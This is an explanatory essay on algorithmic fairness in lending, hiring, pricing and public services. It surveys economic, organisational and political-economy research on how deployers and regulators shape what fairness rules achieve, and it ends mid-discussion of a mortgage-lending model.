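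In the three-result test, a person with an unclear result has a 93% chance of being qualified in group A and a 60% chance in group B. Weighting the groups equally gives everyone with an unclear result a score of about 77%, so the employer has to hire all of them or none. Hiring them all is profitable because most come from group A. People in B then face the same standard as people in A, so their cutoff rises to 8 and 80% of them eventually qualify.

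Deleting group membership from the data does not have this effect. A model trained without it also effectively averages the two scores, but the weights depend on which group tends to have the applicant's other features. An applicant from a school whose students are mostly members of group B receives a score close to B's. Zhu's fixed weights prevent this, and the rule still works fairly well when the training data contain biased labels or unrepresentative samples. It does less to close a gap that has causes beyond the data. If worse schools make it harder for members of group B to qualify, fewer of them will do so even under a common standard.

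### What the regulator needs to see

Rambachan and colleagues study a market in which some employers are prejudiced and employers disagree about which characteristics predict productivity. When the regulator bans the direct use of race or sex, a prejudiced employer has a reason to use every other characteristic, including ones it considers irrelevant to productivity, because each helps it guess who belongs to the group it dislikes.

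An employer that asks for postcodes, for instance, may believe they predict punctuality or may want to avoid people from a certain neighbourhood, and the regulator cannot tell which. Banning postcodes makes honest employers' predictions less accurate, but allowing them helps prejudiced employers discriminate. Rambachan and colleagues call this the flexibility tradeoff.

Full disclosure of an employer's algorithm removes the tradeoff, because the regulator can check whether postcodes predict productivity and allow them only if they do. Discrimination in the model then falls to zero.

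This zero has a narrow meaning because the model counts an employer as discriminating only if its decisions differ from those of an unprejudiced employer. The model also assumes that the regulator wants nothing more than what the unprejudiced employer would choose. The imaginary lender, with its 600 approvals in A and 400 in B, could pass such an inspection because it wants only profit. The model further assumes that employers comply in good faith, which the incentive view gives reasons to doubt. Evidence is needed to determine whether actual disclosure laws change what deployers do.

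Full disclosure could also give a regulator far more information than it can understand. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) consider a regulator that can see only a short summary of a complex model, such as the weight it gives to a few variables. They trained a credit-scoring model on data about more than 200,000 borrowers, with over 500 facts about each, and simulated several kinds of oversight.

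| Oversight | Gap in approval rates between non-minority and minority applicants |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5 percentage points |
| Only a simple formula with a few variables | 3.5 |
| Complex model, summary of its most important variables | 0.9 |
| Complex model, summary of the variables most related to group differences | Close to 0 |

The simple formula was fully transparent, but it predicted repayment considerably worse and removed less than a quarter of the gap. The last option gave the best results for both the lender and the regulator. A lender required to satisfy a summary can still do as it likes with whatever the summary omits, so the summary should cover the variables on which the lender's and the regulator's interests differ. Blattner and colleagues find that a fully transparent model is the better choice only if the conflict of interest is very large or simplifying the model reduces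 its accuracy very little. They used real borrowers but calculated the lender's response, and an actual lender might find ways around the summary that they did not model.

### When to write the rule and when to check it

A regulator also has to decide when to intervene. Gillis and colleagues distinguish the stage a rule covers from the stage when someone checks compliance. A rule can restrict the data before training, the finished model before use, or the results afterwards. A regulator can, for example, write a rule about the finished model but inspect the model only after something goes wrong.

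In one example, a lender can use a risky model, which lends to many people, or a conservative one. A quarter of the time, the training data show that a downturn is certain. Otherwise, there is a two-thirds chance of good times. The lender always prefers the risky model, but the regulator prefers the conservative one when a downturn is certain and the risky one otherwise.

| Regime | Lender's average profit | Regulator's average benefit |
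|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4 | 2 |
| Heavy penalty after any bad result | 2.5 | 2 |
| Audit of every model before use | 3.75 | 2.75 minus the cost of an audit |
| Audit only after a bad result | 3.75 | 2.75 minus a quarter of that cost |

The heavy penalty makes the lender use the conservative model all the time, even when the regulator would prefer more lending. An audit avoids this because it compares the lender's choice with what the data showed when the lender made it, so the lender isn't punished for bad luck. If an audit costs 1 unit, auditing every model leaves the regulator with 1.75, less than with no rule, while auditing only after bad results leaves it with 2.5. The lender chooses the right model either way, because it knows what an audit would find. A ban on certain inputs would achieve nothing here, since the lender would still choose the risky model.

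The same distinction matters for fairness, because a gap in approval rates depends partly on who applies. A regulator that penalises the gap may punish a lender for who applied. If the regulator waits for a bad result, some people will already have suffered it, and the threat of a penalty works only if the regulator is sure to impose it and the penalty is large enough.

### Taxes and subsidies

A regulator can tax unfairness instead of imposing a fixed requirement. *Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets* (Thibodeau, Nekoei and colleagues, 2025) simulated competing health insurers and consumer lenders that set different prices for high-, middle- and low-income customers. In the simulation, a regulator taxed each firm's profits at a rate that depended on how unequally the firm served those groups. An algorithm learned the tax rates by trial and error. The best tax schedule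 made access to the market up to 16% more equal than it was without regulation.

The regulator can work firm by firm because small gaps at each firm limit the gap in the whole market. If each of three insurers covers shares of the groups that are within 2 percentage points of one another, the groups' uninsured shares can differ by at most 6 points. But a small gap in the whole market does not imply small gaps at each firm, because two insurers could each serve a different group and leave the same share of both uninsured.

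Thibodeau and colleagues acknowledge that a firm can also achieve equal rates by serving hardly anyone. To discourage this, they had the regulator maximise the product of the firms' average after-tax profit and a measure of equality. That formula includes customers' gains from being insured only indirectly.

A tax on the gap can also encourage levelling down. Suppose the regulator charges the imaginary lender $30 for every approval by which B trails A. The lender refuses 60 more people in A and approves 30 more in B. It stops there because changing one more decision in either group would cost it more than the $30 it would save. The gap shrinks from 200 to 110, but twice as many people lose a loan as gain one. If the regulator instead paid $100 for each additional approval in B, the lender would approve 100 more people there and refuse no more in A. This subsidy would cost the public $10,000,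 provided the regulator could tell which approvals were additional.

Coate and Loury preferred to reward workers directly. In Penn and Patty's formula, a bonus for workers who get the better job raises r but does not change the employer's standard. With the original rates of 0.8 and 0.3, increasing r from 10 to 12 raises the cutoff from 5 to 6.

Subsidies nevertheless practically eliminated discrimination in a laboratory experiment. Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018), in *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, first created statistical discrimination in a simple labour market and then subsidised firms for hiring from the group that had suffered it. The size and duration of the subsidies made little difference. However, a laboratory market leaves out most of the ways a real employer could collect a subsidy cheaply.

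### Who gains from a fair pricing rule

Even a rule that specifies exactly which gap to close may leave the deployer a choice that affects its customers. *Learning Fair Demand Models* (Elmachtoub, Kim and Tan, 2026) studies a seller that charges two groups different prices. One team estimates from past sales how strongly each group reacts to price, and another uses the estimates to find the most profitable prices. The seller can bring the prices closer together by having the first team adjust its estimates or the second team adjust the prices.

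Suppose the groups are the same size, past prices were similar for both, and the seller has to narrow the gap only slightly. If the rule limits the gap in prices, customers are better off when the seller applies it to the estimates, because both groups then pay less. If the rule limits the gap in the share of each group that buys, customers are better off when the seller applies it to the prices.

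The two rules have opposite effects because the group that pays more may also buy more. With the figures in one of the paper's examples, the most profitable prices are 7.25 for one group, of which 42% buy, and 11 for the other, of which 45% buy. A rule on prices lowers the higher price, while a rule on purchases can raise it so that fewer people in that group buy.

When the estimates are accurate, the seller earns more by applying either rule to the prices. A seller free to choose would therefore do so, which is worse for customers under a price rule and better for them under a purchase rule. Capping the highest price, or setting a minimum for the lowest purchase rate, avoids the problem because it leads to the same prices at either stage.

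In a case study of vaccination against tick-borne encephalitis that grouped customers by income, applying the purchase rule to the prices was better for both the seller and the customers. Under the other fairness criteria, neither stage was best on every measure.

Elmachtoub and colleagues also tested equal prediction error, a standard metric from machine learning. If one group's purchases are inherently harder to predict, the seller can equalise the errors only by making its predictions for the other group worse, which is strict levelling down in accuracy. The seller can overestimate how sensitive the other group is to price, which lowers that group's price, or underestimate it, which raises the price. Both options satisfy the metric equally well, and standard software returns only one of them. If each is equally likely, tightening the constraint at first leaves customers worse off on average.

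### Firms that do not act as one calculating person

A common-sense objection is that these models treat a deployer as a single person who can calculate costs precisely. Few lenders could say how much one more refusal would cost them, and departments of the same firm often want different things.

Some of the models already allow for more than one decision maker. Rambachan and colleagues model many employers with different prejudices and beliefs, and Thibodeau and colleagues model competing firms. Blattner and colleagues intend their analysis to cover conflicts inside a firm too, such as an employer who worries that a hiring manager's model makes too few offers to minority applicants. In the pricing study, a seller that builds the fairness constraint into its estimates can let its sales staff keep pursuing profit and commissions. When a firm is divided into teams, different people look for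 the cheapest way to meet the rule, and they may find a different one.

Finding the least costly way to comply does not take much calculation. Branch managers who have to equalise approval rates while protecting profits could turn away a few of their weakest applicants in A each month, accept a few of the strongest rejected applicants in B, and compare what each change cost. They would end up near 133 and 67.

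Mistakes, such as the choice of total costs as the label in the health algorithm, are harder for this view to explain. A deployer that misunderstands its own interests may pass up a fairer option that would have cost it nothing, and a model that assumes deployers calculate perfectly will not predict this.

Some deployers also want the fairer result. The French firms that volunteered for anonymous CVs had tended to favour minority candidates. The view is testable only if the deployer's objective is specified in advance. If any motive can count as a cost, including a firm's dislike of a less diverse workforce, the view fits any behaviour. Once the objective is specified, the view predicts that the imaginary lender will approve fewer applicants in total under selection-rate parity unless the rule forbids this. Finding out how often real firms behave this way takes evidence such as Meta's record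 with its advertising system.

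## The view that the organisation decides what a fair algorithm does

Most of the economic models assume the deployer has a single objective, but researchers who study organisations start from the fact that many people share each decision. They see fairness as a property of the whole process, so they think a model's metrics are a poor guide to what happens to people.

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025), a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, argues that people who look for fairness in an algorithm's statistics are looking at the wrong kind of thing. Even if ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS, he argues, courts that used such scores would still be jailing some defendants for crimes they might commit, and the defendants would still struggle to understand or challenge the scores. Comparing groups cannot reveal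 either problem.

His main example is hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows none has let outsiders test whether the products predict job performance. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background of a recorded interview, one product gave the candidate a much higher score. Such a product could treat every group alike and still judge everybody badly. Employers also use these tools mostly to fill low-paid jobs in shops and call centres, so people on low incomes bear most of the harm, which a metric calculated within one system can't capture.

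Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018), in *POTs*, make a similar argument in software engineering terms. They distinguish a requirement, which describes the world (policing should not harm minorities more than other people), from a specification, which describes the machine (it should share patrols fairly among neighbourhoods). A machine that meets the specification will satisfy the requirement only if its designers were right about the world. If an encounter with the police is more dangerous for members of a minority, a fair share of patrols will still harm them more.

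In 2019 the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and his co-authors named five errors of abstraction, or traps, that designers make. Designers fall into the framing trap when they model the algorithm but leave out the people and institutions around it, the portability trap when they move a tool to a setting where it does not fit, and the formalism trap when they take a formula for the full meaning of fairness. They fall into the ripple effect trap when they overlook how new software changes the behaviour and values of the people already there, and the solutionism trap when they assume that the remedy has to be technical.

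### Values, policies and individual rulings

Narayanan uses "bureaucracy" neutrally, to mean any public or private organisation in which senior people make policy and others apply it. In an algorithmic bureaucracy, software does part of this work. He compares algorithmic bureaucracies with ordinary ones at three levels.

| Level | Traditional bureaucracy | Algorithmic bureaucracy |
|---|---|---|
| Values and goals | Officials work them out while making policy and rarely state them | Somebody has to state them explicitly |
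| Policies | Officials give priority to certain categories of people | Developers train a model, write rules into software, or both |
| Individual rulings | Front-line staff decide | Staff and software decide together |

The first row draws on a 1959 paper by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, *The Science of "Muddling Through"*. Lindblom argued that no official can first rank her values and then look for the policy that serves them best, though many people imagine that officials work this way. An official has no fixed rule for trading low taxes against good schools, and finds out how much she values each only when she has to choose between particular budgets. Two officials can also agree on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it.

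A developer who trains a model cannot muddle through in this way, because the training procedure needs an objective. When officials cannot supply one, Narayanan writes, the most persistent party tends to get its preferred goal into the software, or the developers choose whatever is technically convenient. He argues that the move to algorithms in organ transplants has favoured saving the most lives or years of life over other considerations, such as which patients are more deserving, with hardly any public discussion. He suggests that officials might have to settle their goals while the developers build the system, so that officials can see which decisions each version would produce and revise their goals.

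The last row goes back to Michael Lipsky, another political scientist, who studied teachers, police officers and welfare workers and called them street-level bureaucrats. They have too many cases, too little time and rules that never cover every situation, so they have to use discretion. Lipsky argued that their habits and shortcuts in effect become the policy that the public experiences.

Narayanan illustrates the need for discretion with the example of a Facebook content moderator who had almost none. She came across a photograph of a White family with a Black child, with a caption saying that a home is not a home without a pet. She could not persuade her manager to remove it, apparently because the rules did not cover an insult that arose only from the picture and the caption together. A caseworker with more freedom can use an odd case to rethink what a rule is for, whereas a trained model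 applies the boundary it has already learned unless a person reviews the result.

Discretion also gives front-line staff power over a fairness intervention. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, model a strategic decision maker who chooses an algorithm and a practical decision maker who reviews its recommendations. If the reviewer can change any recommendation, the strategist has no control over which values the system serves. Even if the reviewer can change only a small share, a strategist who ignores this may choose the wrong algorithm. A cautious strategist would choose the algorithm A that solves

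max over A of [ min over π of F(π) ],

where π is a way in which reviewers might decide when they use A, and F measures how well their decisions serve the strategist's aims.

For example, an imaginary employment service wants to narrow a gap between two groups. The first algorithm would narrow it by 5 percentage points if caseworkers always followed it, but by only 1 point if they made the most damaging changes they could. The second would narrow it by 4 points if always followed and by 3 points in the worst case. A strategist who ignores the changes caseworkers might make picks the first algorithm, while one who plans for the worst case picks the second.

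Assuming the worst case is harsh, since caseworkers often know things about a person that the algorithm does not. Tschiatschek and colleagues stress that well-meaning reviewers can also do damage when nobody has told them the aim. A caseworker who thinks the service wants only to get people into jobs quickly may undo a policy meant to encourage some of them to retrain. Field studies of judges and caseworkers are needed to find out how often staff redirect an intervention.

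### One risk score and two employment policies

Several countries' employment services predict which newly unemployed people will still be out of work a year later. The same prediction can support opposite policies. The Flemish service in Belgium uses it to contact the people at highest risk first. Austria's service proposed to concentrate its support on people with middling prospects, arguing that expensive programmes would make little difference to the rest. Its algorithm also counted care duties against women but not men.

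The policy can reverse the effect of a score. Suppose that 60 of every 100 women and 40 of every 100 men have high-risk scores, and that training lowers each person's chance of long-term unemployment by 10 percentage points. If the service trains everyone with a high score, the women's rate falls by 6 points and the men's by 4, so a gap that disadvantages women narrows by 2 points. If it excludes high scorers and trains everyone else, the women's rate falls by 4 points and the men's by 6, so the gap widens by 2 points. The scores, and every fairness metric calculated from them, are the same in both cases.

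In *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods*, Zezulka and Genin (2024) simulated both policies on 32,148 jobseekers, using Swiss records from 2003. They first estimated how much each of six programmes would help each person and calculated risk scores. Under the actual practice, 43.6% of women and 39.7% of men became long-term unemployed, a gap of 3.9 percentage points. The table shows the gap that would remain if caseworkers took people in order of priority and put each into the most helpful programme with a free place.

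| Who goes first | Gap with existing places | Gap with five times as many places |
|---|---|---|
| Highest risk | 3.2 points | 0.9 points |
| Middle risk | 3.4 points | 1.2 points |
| Highest risk, with scores constrained to satisfy equal opportunity | 4.1 points | 3.0 points |

Both policies narrowed the gap by similar amounts when they used the unconstrained scores. Overall long-term unemployment was 38.6% under both, so the Austrian-style policy was no more efficient. Only the fairness constraint widened the gap. The constraint was equal opportunity in the technical sense, which is one half of error-rate balance. It requires the system to identify the same share of women as of men among people who will become long-term unemployed. To achieve this, the software lowered women's risk scores relative to men's, so women lost places in the useful programmes. The women's long-term unemployment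 rate was half a point higher than with the unconstrained scores, and the men's was 0.4 points lower.

The number of places mattered far more than the order in which people got them. The two most effective programmes each reduced the risk of long-term unemployment by about 11 points, but they were also the smallest. Job-search programmes, which were among the most common, slightly increased the risk on average. The study therefore strongly supports the claim that a model's metrics are a poor guide to results, but gives less support to the idea that the choice between these two policies determines those results, at least in Switzerland, where the budget had more influence.

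These results are simulated. They assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the caseworkers' assignments and people's later employment, and that programmes would work as well at five times the size. If a course helps one jobseeker partly by putting her ahead of another, expanding it would achieve less. Zezulka and Genin argue that deployers should forecast how a fairness constraint will affect people before imposing it, not that such constraints always do harm. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) also warn, in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, that equal performance across groups is not a reliable sign that a model is fair when the data accurately represent a population with real disparities.

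### Compliance in form

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights law. The law was vague about what employers had to do, so they created equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. These showed a commitment to the law whether or not they changed who got hired or promoted, and judges came to accept them as evidence of fair treatment. Unlike the cheapest-response argument in the previous section, this account of symbolic compliance doesn't assume that managers calculate anything. They may copy other firms and sincerely believe that what they copy works.

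*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) uses the related idea of decoupling. Policy can be decoupled from daily practice, as when a company publishes principles that its teams do not follow. Practice can also be decoupled from results, as when a team completes every step of a fairness review but the product treats people no better. The second kind is more likely when results are hard to measure, as they often are in fairness work.

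*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025, provides some direct evidence for this view. The few studies that looked closely at finance, healthcare and human resources, where anti-discrimination and privacy laws already apply, found that organisations often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely gave it systematic support or assigned anyone with the expertise to do it.

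### What fairness staff report

*Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) helps to explain why a company can support fairness in general but neglect it in a particular product. It reports interviews with 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at ten companies, and a survey of another 267. Many teams could not check for gaps between groups because they did not know which groups their users belonged to. For instance, companies that sell software to American schools are usually not allowed to collect each pupil's race or sex. One team working on hiring built a tool that guessed sex and ethnicity from names and internet addresses, but decided not to use it because they found it unreliable.

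The practitioners also looked to the data for solutions, whereas most researchers tended to treat the data as fixed and adjust the model. Among survey respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, 73% had collected more training data. This costs money, and an engineer working on automated essay marking did not know how to find more high-scoring essays by African American students, which were very rare in the data, without paying people to mark everything. Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, drew on interviews and workshops with 33 practitioners and found that teams also struggled to decide which groups to compare, and that business pressures led them to put paying customers ahead of marginalised groups.

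Ali and colleagues conducted 25 interviews, mostly with people who worked on AI ethics at technology companies, and deadlines came up repeatedly. Product managers controlled the time and money, and senior leaders set launch dates with investors in mind. Teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training a model, when any serious change would delay the launch. Some ethics staff therefore avoided the word "fairness" and offered to help make a better product. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships this persuasion depended on, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

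Promotion criteria also worked against them, because companies judged teams by figures such as revenue and monthly users. The same intern had to look for proof that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restricting it, and he never saw evidence that strong. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* and found that 11 did their responsible-AI work as volunteers, outside their official jobs. Volunteers had trouble getting credit for this work in performance reviews. In several cases the organisation created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to go into use.

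People who objected took the personal risk. Ali and colleagues describe a man who had started his company's AI ethics work and then left, because he expected that he would one day find a serious problem and have to become a whistleblower without protection. People from marginalised backgrounds often felt the strongest duty to speak up, and interviewees thought these people also had the most to lose by doing so.

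Ali and colleagues also interviewed a director outside the ethics team, who said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness staff and that fairness problems rarely came up there. Academics had publicly criticised his part of the company for racial bias several times. In a case like this, some employees know about a gap, but the person who could close it does not accept that it exists.

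These samples are not representative. Holstein and colleagues deliberately approached teams whose products had received bad publicity, and they warn that their interviewees may have been unusually motivated. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements.

### What has changed since

Deng and colleagues found that companies had made progress. In the early studies, developers usually tested for fairness after a scandal or because one colleague insisted. Since 2023, more companies have had regular tests, specialist staff and internal review boards, and some count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets. The use of checklists has changed in the same way. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* describes how Madaio and other researchers designed a checklist with 48 practitioners from a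 dozen companies, knowing that a procedure could not settle conflicts between values. Teams rarely used such lists at first, but Madaio's later research found that by 2024 data scientists and product managers were adapting them to their own work.

Funding and authority have changed less. More than 120 of the 161 studies, including recent ones, report that companies give responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development, and more than 120 report a lack of knowledge or training. Some practitioners ran every fairness metric in a software toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they picked to justify the model. Staff often cite current or future regulation to get a budget, so the law has effects beyond empty paperwork. But they also fear that their reviews will become a formality without enough time and people.

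The newest interviews fit this pattern. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), fairness often came second to model accuracy, delivery deadlines and product features. Six participants treated fairness as negotiable, and four treated it as a core value. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) reports exhaustion among practitioners whose employers had repeatedly put off their concerns. When these practitioners feel isolated, their employers are more likely to release systems without proper scrutiny.

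### The technical reply

Defenders of technical design can answer that organisations are very hard to measure, while a developer can fix a faulty model today. Of the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments. Interviews are good evidence of what staff think gets in their way, but they cannot show how much better off applicants or patients would be if a company moved its fairness review earlier or gave its ethics staff a veto.

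The new label in the health algorithm, for instance, needed no reform of the hospitals. Design also mattered in the Swiss study, where assigning people to programmes based on how much each was predicted to help them reduced long-term unemployment by about 1.5 points more than assigning them at random. With five times as many programme places, the advantage was about 3.7 points.

Narayanan accepts part of this reply. He agrees that bias is easier to quantify in a centralised automated system than in a traditional one, and he lists deployers that acted once they knew of a problem. Amazon scrapped a gender-biased CV screener, and a British police force changed a risk tool over concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. But he counts only a few such cases and credits them to public scrutiny and legal pressure. Campaigners have found it harder to win explanations and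 appeals, because these require staff, and many deployers automated to save on staff.

He also wants to measure more of the process. Most research on bail algorithms compares how well judges and software predict crime, and doesn't address how dangerous a defendant must be before jail is justified. The legal scholars Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention does grave harm, and that no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify it. If that is right, a court could make its risk score equally accurate for every group and still jail people it should have released.

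## The view that the central question is who chooses the objective

However accurate a court's risk score is, someone still has to decide whether the court should jail people for crimes they have not committed. Political economy is the study of who holds power over resources and rules, and how that power shapes decisions. Researchers who apply it to algorithms ask who owns the data and the system, who sets its objective, who pays for a fix, who can refuse, and which options nobody considers.

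Hospitals and insurers held the records and chose the health algorithm, while the healthier patients who lost places would bear most of the harm from the new label. Patients could turn down a place on the programme but could not opt out of the score that ranked them. The researchers also treated the number of places as fixed, so they did not compare the new label with a larger programme.

Narayanan criticises the habit of treating budgets as fixed. Collecting data and building a model cost money that an office could spend helping more people. He cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, a welfare programme does more good by widening access than by identifying the neediest more accurately.

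### How a profit maximiser passes a fairness test

Kasy and Abebe argue that the leading fairness metrics use the deployer's objective as the standard of fairness. To prove this, they suppose that merit is either 1 or 0, a hire costs c, which lies between 0 and 1, and an employer can predict everyone's merit perfectly. Hiring someone with merit 1 earns 1 − c, and hiring someone with merit 0 loses c. An employer free to maximise profit therefore hires everyone with merit 1 and nobody else. The average merit of those it hires is 1 in every group, so predictive parity holds.

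Error-rate balance holds too, because the employer makes no wrong decisions. If 80 of 100 applicants in group A are qualified and 20 of 100 in group B, the employer hires exactly those applicants and passes both tests. The proof does not depend on why the groups differ. An employer can fail predictive parity only if it departs from profit maximisation (for instance, out of dislike for a group), mismeasures merit, or cannot predict merit perfectly.

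Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, extended the result to employers that earn almost as much as they would with perfect foresight. Let R be the profit per applicant that such an employer forgoes. Among people of equal merit, the difference between two groups' chances of being hired is at most R times a number that depends on the wage and the size of the groups. If the wage is 0.5, the groups are equally large and half of each is qualified, that number is 16. An employer that forgoes 0.001 per applicant, or 0.4% of the maximum profit, can then have a gap of at most 1.6 percentage points. If it forgoes 4%, the limit rises to 16 points.

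Perfect foresight is a demanding benchmark. The imaginary lender in the first section earned 10 units from group A but would have earned 20 with perfect foresight. When a deployer predicts imperfectly, fairness metrics can conflict with profit and with one another, as the earlier sections showed. The proof therefore weakens the case for the metrics as a description of a fair society more than the case for using them to constrain today's systems. Kasy also makes an exception for selection-rate parity, which does not refer to merit.

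### What the metrics leave out

Kasy and Abebe identify three limits of these metrics. One is that any inequality justified by merit counts as fair, whatever caused the differences in merit. Kasy imagines a company that promotes the employees it expects to contribute most to profits. Its algorithm passes over a Black woman because she is likely to have children and a Black man because he is likely to care for elderly relatives, since these responsibilities might make them less available outside regular hours. An economist who defines discrimination as a departure from profit maximisation would find nothing wrong with this.

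The metrics also cover only what happens inside the algorithm. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 people, half of them qualified. Everyone in group A already has one unit of income from elsewhere, and a job adds one unit. With a subsidy for hiring from group B, an employer hires all 100 people in B and the 50 qualified people in A, so everybody has at least one unit. If the government abolishes the subsidy, the employer hires only the 50 qualified people in each group. Predictive parity now holds, which it did not before, but 50 people in group B have no income.

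The remaining limit is that the metrics ignore inequality within groups. In another of Kasy and Abebe's examples, scaled here to 100 people per group, group A has 25 people at each merit level from 0 to 3, and group B has 50 people with merit 1 and 50 with merit 2. Hiring costs 0.7 per person, so the employer hires everyone with merit of at least 1. Average merit among those hired is 2 in group A and 1.5 in group B. If a law then requires predictive parity, the employer can comply by dismissing the 50 people in B with merit 1, which reduces its profit by 15 units, or by hiring the 25 people in A with merit 0, which reduces it by 17.5. The cheaper option takes jobs from the less productive half of group B without benefiting anyone else.

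Kasy and Abebe also looked for these tensions in the COMPAS data from Broward County. They counted defendants with scores above 4 as flagged, estimated how scores affected time in jail, and compared the actual scores with two hypothetical alternatives. One lowered every Black defendant's score by a point and raised every White defendant's by a point. The other predicted reoffending perfectly.

| Scores | Share of flagged defendants who reoffended (Black / White) | Average days in jail (Black / White) | Range of jail time across the middle half of defendants |
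|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted by race | 67% / 55% | 49 / 37 | 24 days |
| Actual | 64% / 60% | 53 / 29 | 25 days |
| Perfect prediction | 100% / 100% | 66 / 43 | 60 days |

Predictive parity improves with each row. The racial gap in jail time nearly doubles between the first two rows, from 12 days to about 23, then stays there. Perfect prediction mainly increases inequality between individuals. It also raises the overall average jail time from 44 to 57 days, probably in part because this scenario gives the maximum score of 10 to everyone who reoffended. The estimates rest on the strong assumption that defendants with the same recorded features received different scores for reasons unrelated to their jail time.

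### Working backwards from decisions to priorities

A deployer rarely publishes how much it values different people's gains, but its decisions imply an answer. Kasy and Abebe propose calculating inverse welfare weights, the weights on people's gains that would make the observed decisions the best possible ones. If ω (omega) is the weight on a person, Y₁ − Y₀ is what that person gains from a favourable decision, and c is the decision's cost, the best policy is to decide in their favour when

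ω × (Y₁ − Y₀) > c.

Anyone who received a favourable decision must therefore have a weight above c / (Y₁ − Y₀), and anyone who did not must have a weight below it.

An imaginary employment office pays $2,000 for each training place. Training raises later earnings by $2,500 for people in group A and $4,000 for people in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from training | $2,500 | $4,000 |
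| Cost divided by gain | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Decision | Train everyone | Train nobody |
| Implied weight | Above 0.8 | Below 0.5 |

The office is acting as if a dollar for someone in group A were worth more than 1.6 times as much as a dollar for someone in group B. Kasy and Abebe treat such weights as one measure of people's effective social power. The weights are not evidence of intent, because an office that had never estimated the gains could make the same decisions. They can also be uninformative. If the office trained everyone in both groups, the weights would have to exceed 0.8 for group A and 0.5 for group B, so the office could be favouring either group or neither.

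Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, applied this kind of reasoning to PROGRESA, a large Mexican anti-poverty programme. They used experimental data to estimate how much the programme improved each household's consumption, child health and school attendance, and then found the weights that best explained how the programme ranked households. The ranking implied a weight on indigenous households 11.7% lower than on others, even though indigenous households were more likely to receive a place. This estimate accounts for the fact that indigenous households benefited much more than others. An ordinary comparison of selection rates does not, and would suggest that the programme favoured them.

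Both can be true. For example, if indigenous households gain 200 units and others gain 100, weighting indigenous households' gain by 0.8 gives them a score of 160, compared with 100 for the others, so they still rank first.

The choice of outcome matters as much as the choice of people. Björkegren and colleagues calculated that a policymaker who cared only about schooling would prioritize richer households, while one who cared only about health would prioritize indigenous households. The analyst has the same power over the audit, because the method gives no value to outcomes the analyst leaves out. The method also needs a large dataset and an experiment that covers both eligible and ineligible people, which few private deployers would offer an outsider.

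### Who owns the means of prediction

In *The Means of Prediction*, Kasy (2025) extends the argument from single decisions to the AI industry. The title refers to the data, computing power, expertise and energy that AI systems require. Those who control these resources choose what the systems maximise. Facebook's algorithms, for example, maximise engagement and profit, as their owners intended. If they also spread misinformation, Kasy sees this as a conflict of interest between the owners and the public rather than a mistake by engineers in specifying the goal.

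The economist David Autor (2026), reviewing the book, considers the objection that breakfast cereals also have owners who want profit, and customers who dislike a cereal can refuse to buy it. Kasy answers by comparing AI with the enclosure of common land, which raised farm output but enriched large landowners at the expense of small farmers. AI companies have similarly taken control of writing, pictures and personal records that people put online without expecting anyone to train a model on them.

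Refusing to share data gives an individual little protection. A lender can predict how someone will repay from the records of thousands of similar people, even without that person's own record. Kasy concludes that control over data has to be collective. He also expects owners to change their objectives only when other people have what he calls "strategic leverage" over their profits.

Kasy favours democratic control in workplaces, schools and companies as well as in national politics. One method is sortition, which draws members of a temporary decision-making body at random, as courts do with juries. Another is liquid democracy, in which people vote on each issue themselves or lend their vote to someone they trust, and can take it back at any time. He wants citizens to make the decisions themselves because organisations often overrule people they only consult.

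Kasy answers the objection that AI is too complicated for democratic control by arguing that most social problems come from the decision a system makes, and that different learning algorithms give roughly the same predictions. Autor agrees and notes that voters can decide who has right of way at a crossing without understanding engines. Tao (2026), in *From Democratic Control to Generative Risk*, thinks Kasy's book may understate technical matters such as explainability. This criticism has some merit, because a citizens' panel could choose a sensible objective and still be unable to tell whether the system is optimizing for it. Autor also notes that Kasy does not fully settle whether his argument is about AI in particular or concentrated corporate power in general.

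### When no cut-off helps the worse-off group

Control over the objective matters most when the decision rule itself offers no way to help. Zhang (2024), in *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, describes such a case with a model of mortgage lending. Each applicant has some chance of paying on time, and the lender approves everyone above a cut-off. A borrower who pays on time becomes more likely to pay in future, by an amount k. A borrower who pays late becomes less likely to, by c times k. Here c measures how severe the penalty for late payment is. For a borrower whose chance of paying on time is π, the expected change is

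k × [π − c × (1 − π)].

This is positive only if π is greater than c / (1 + c). Below that level, approval harms the borrower on average.

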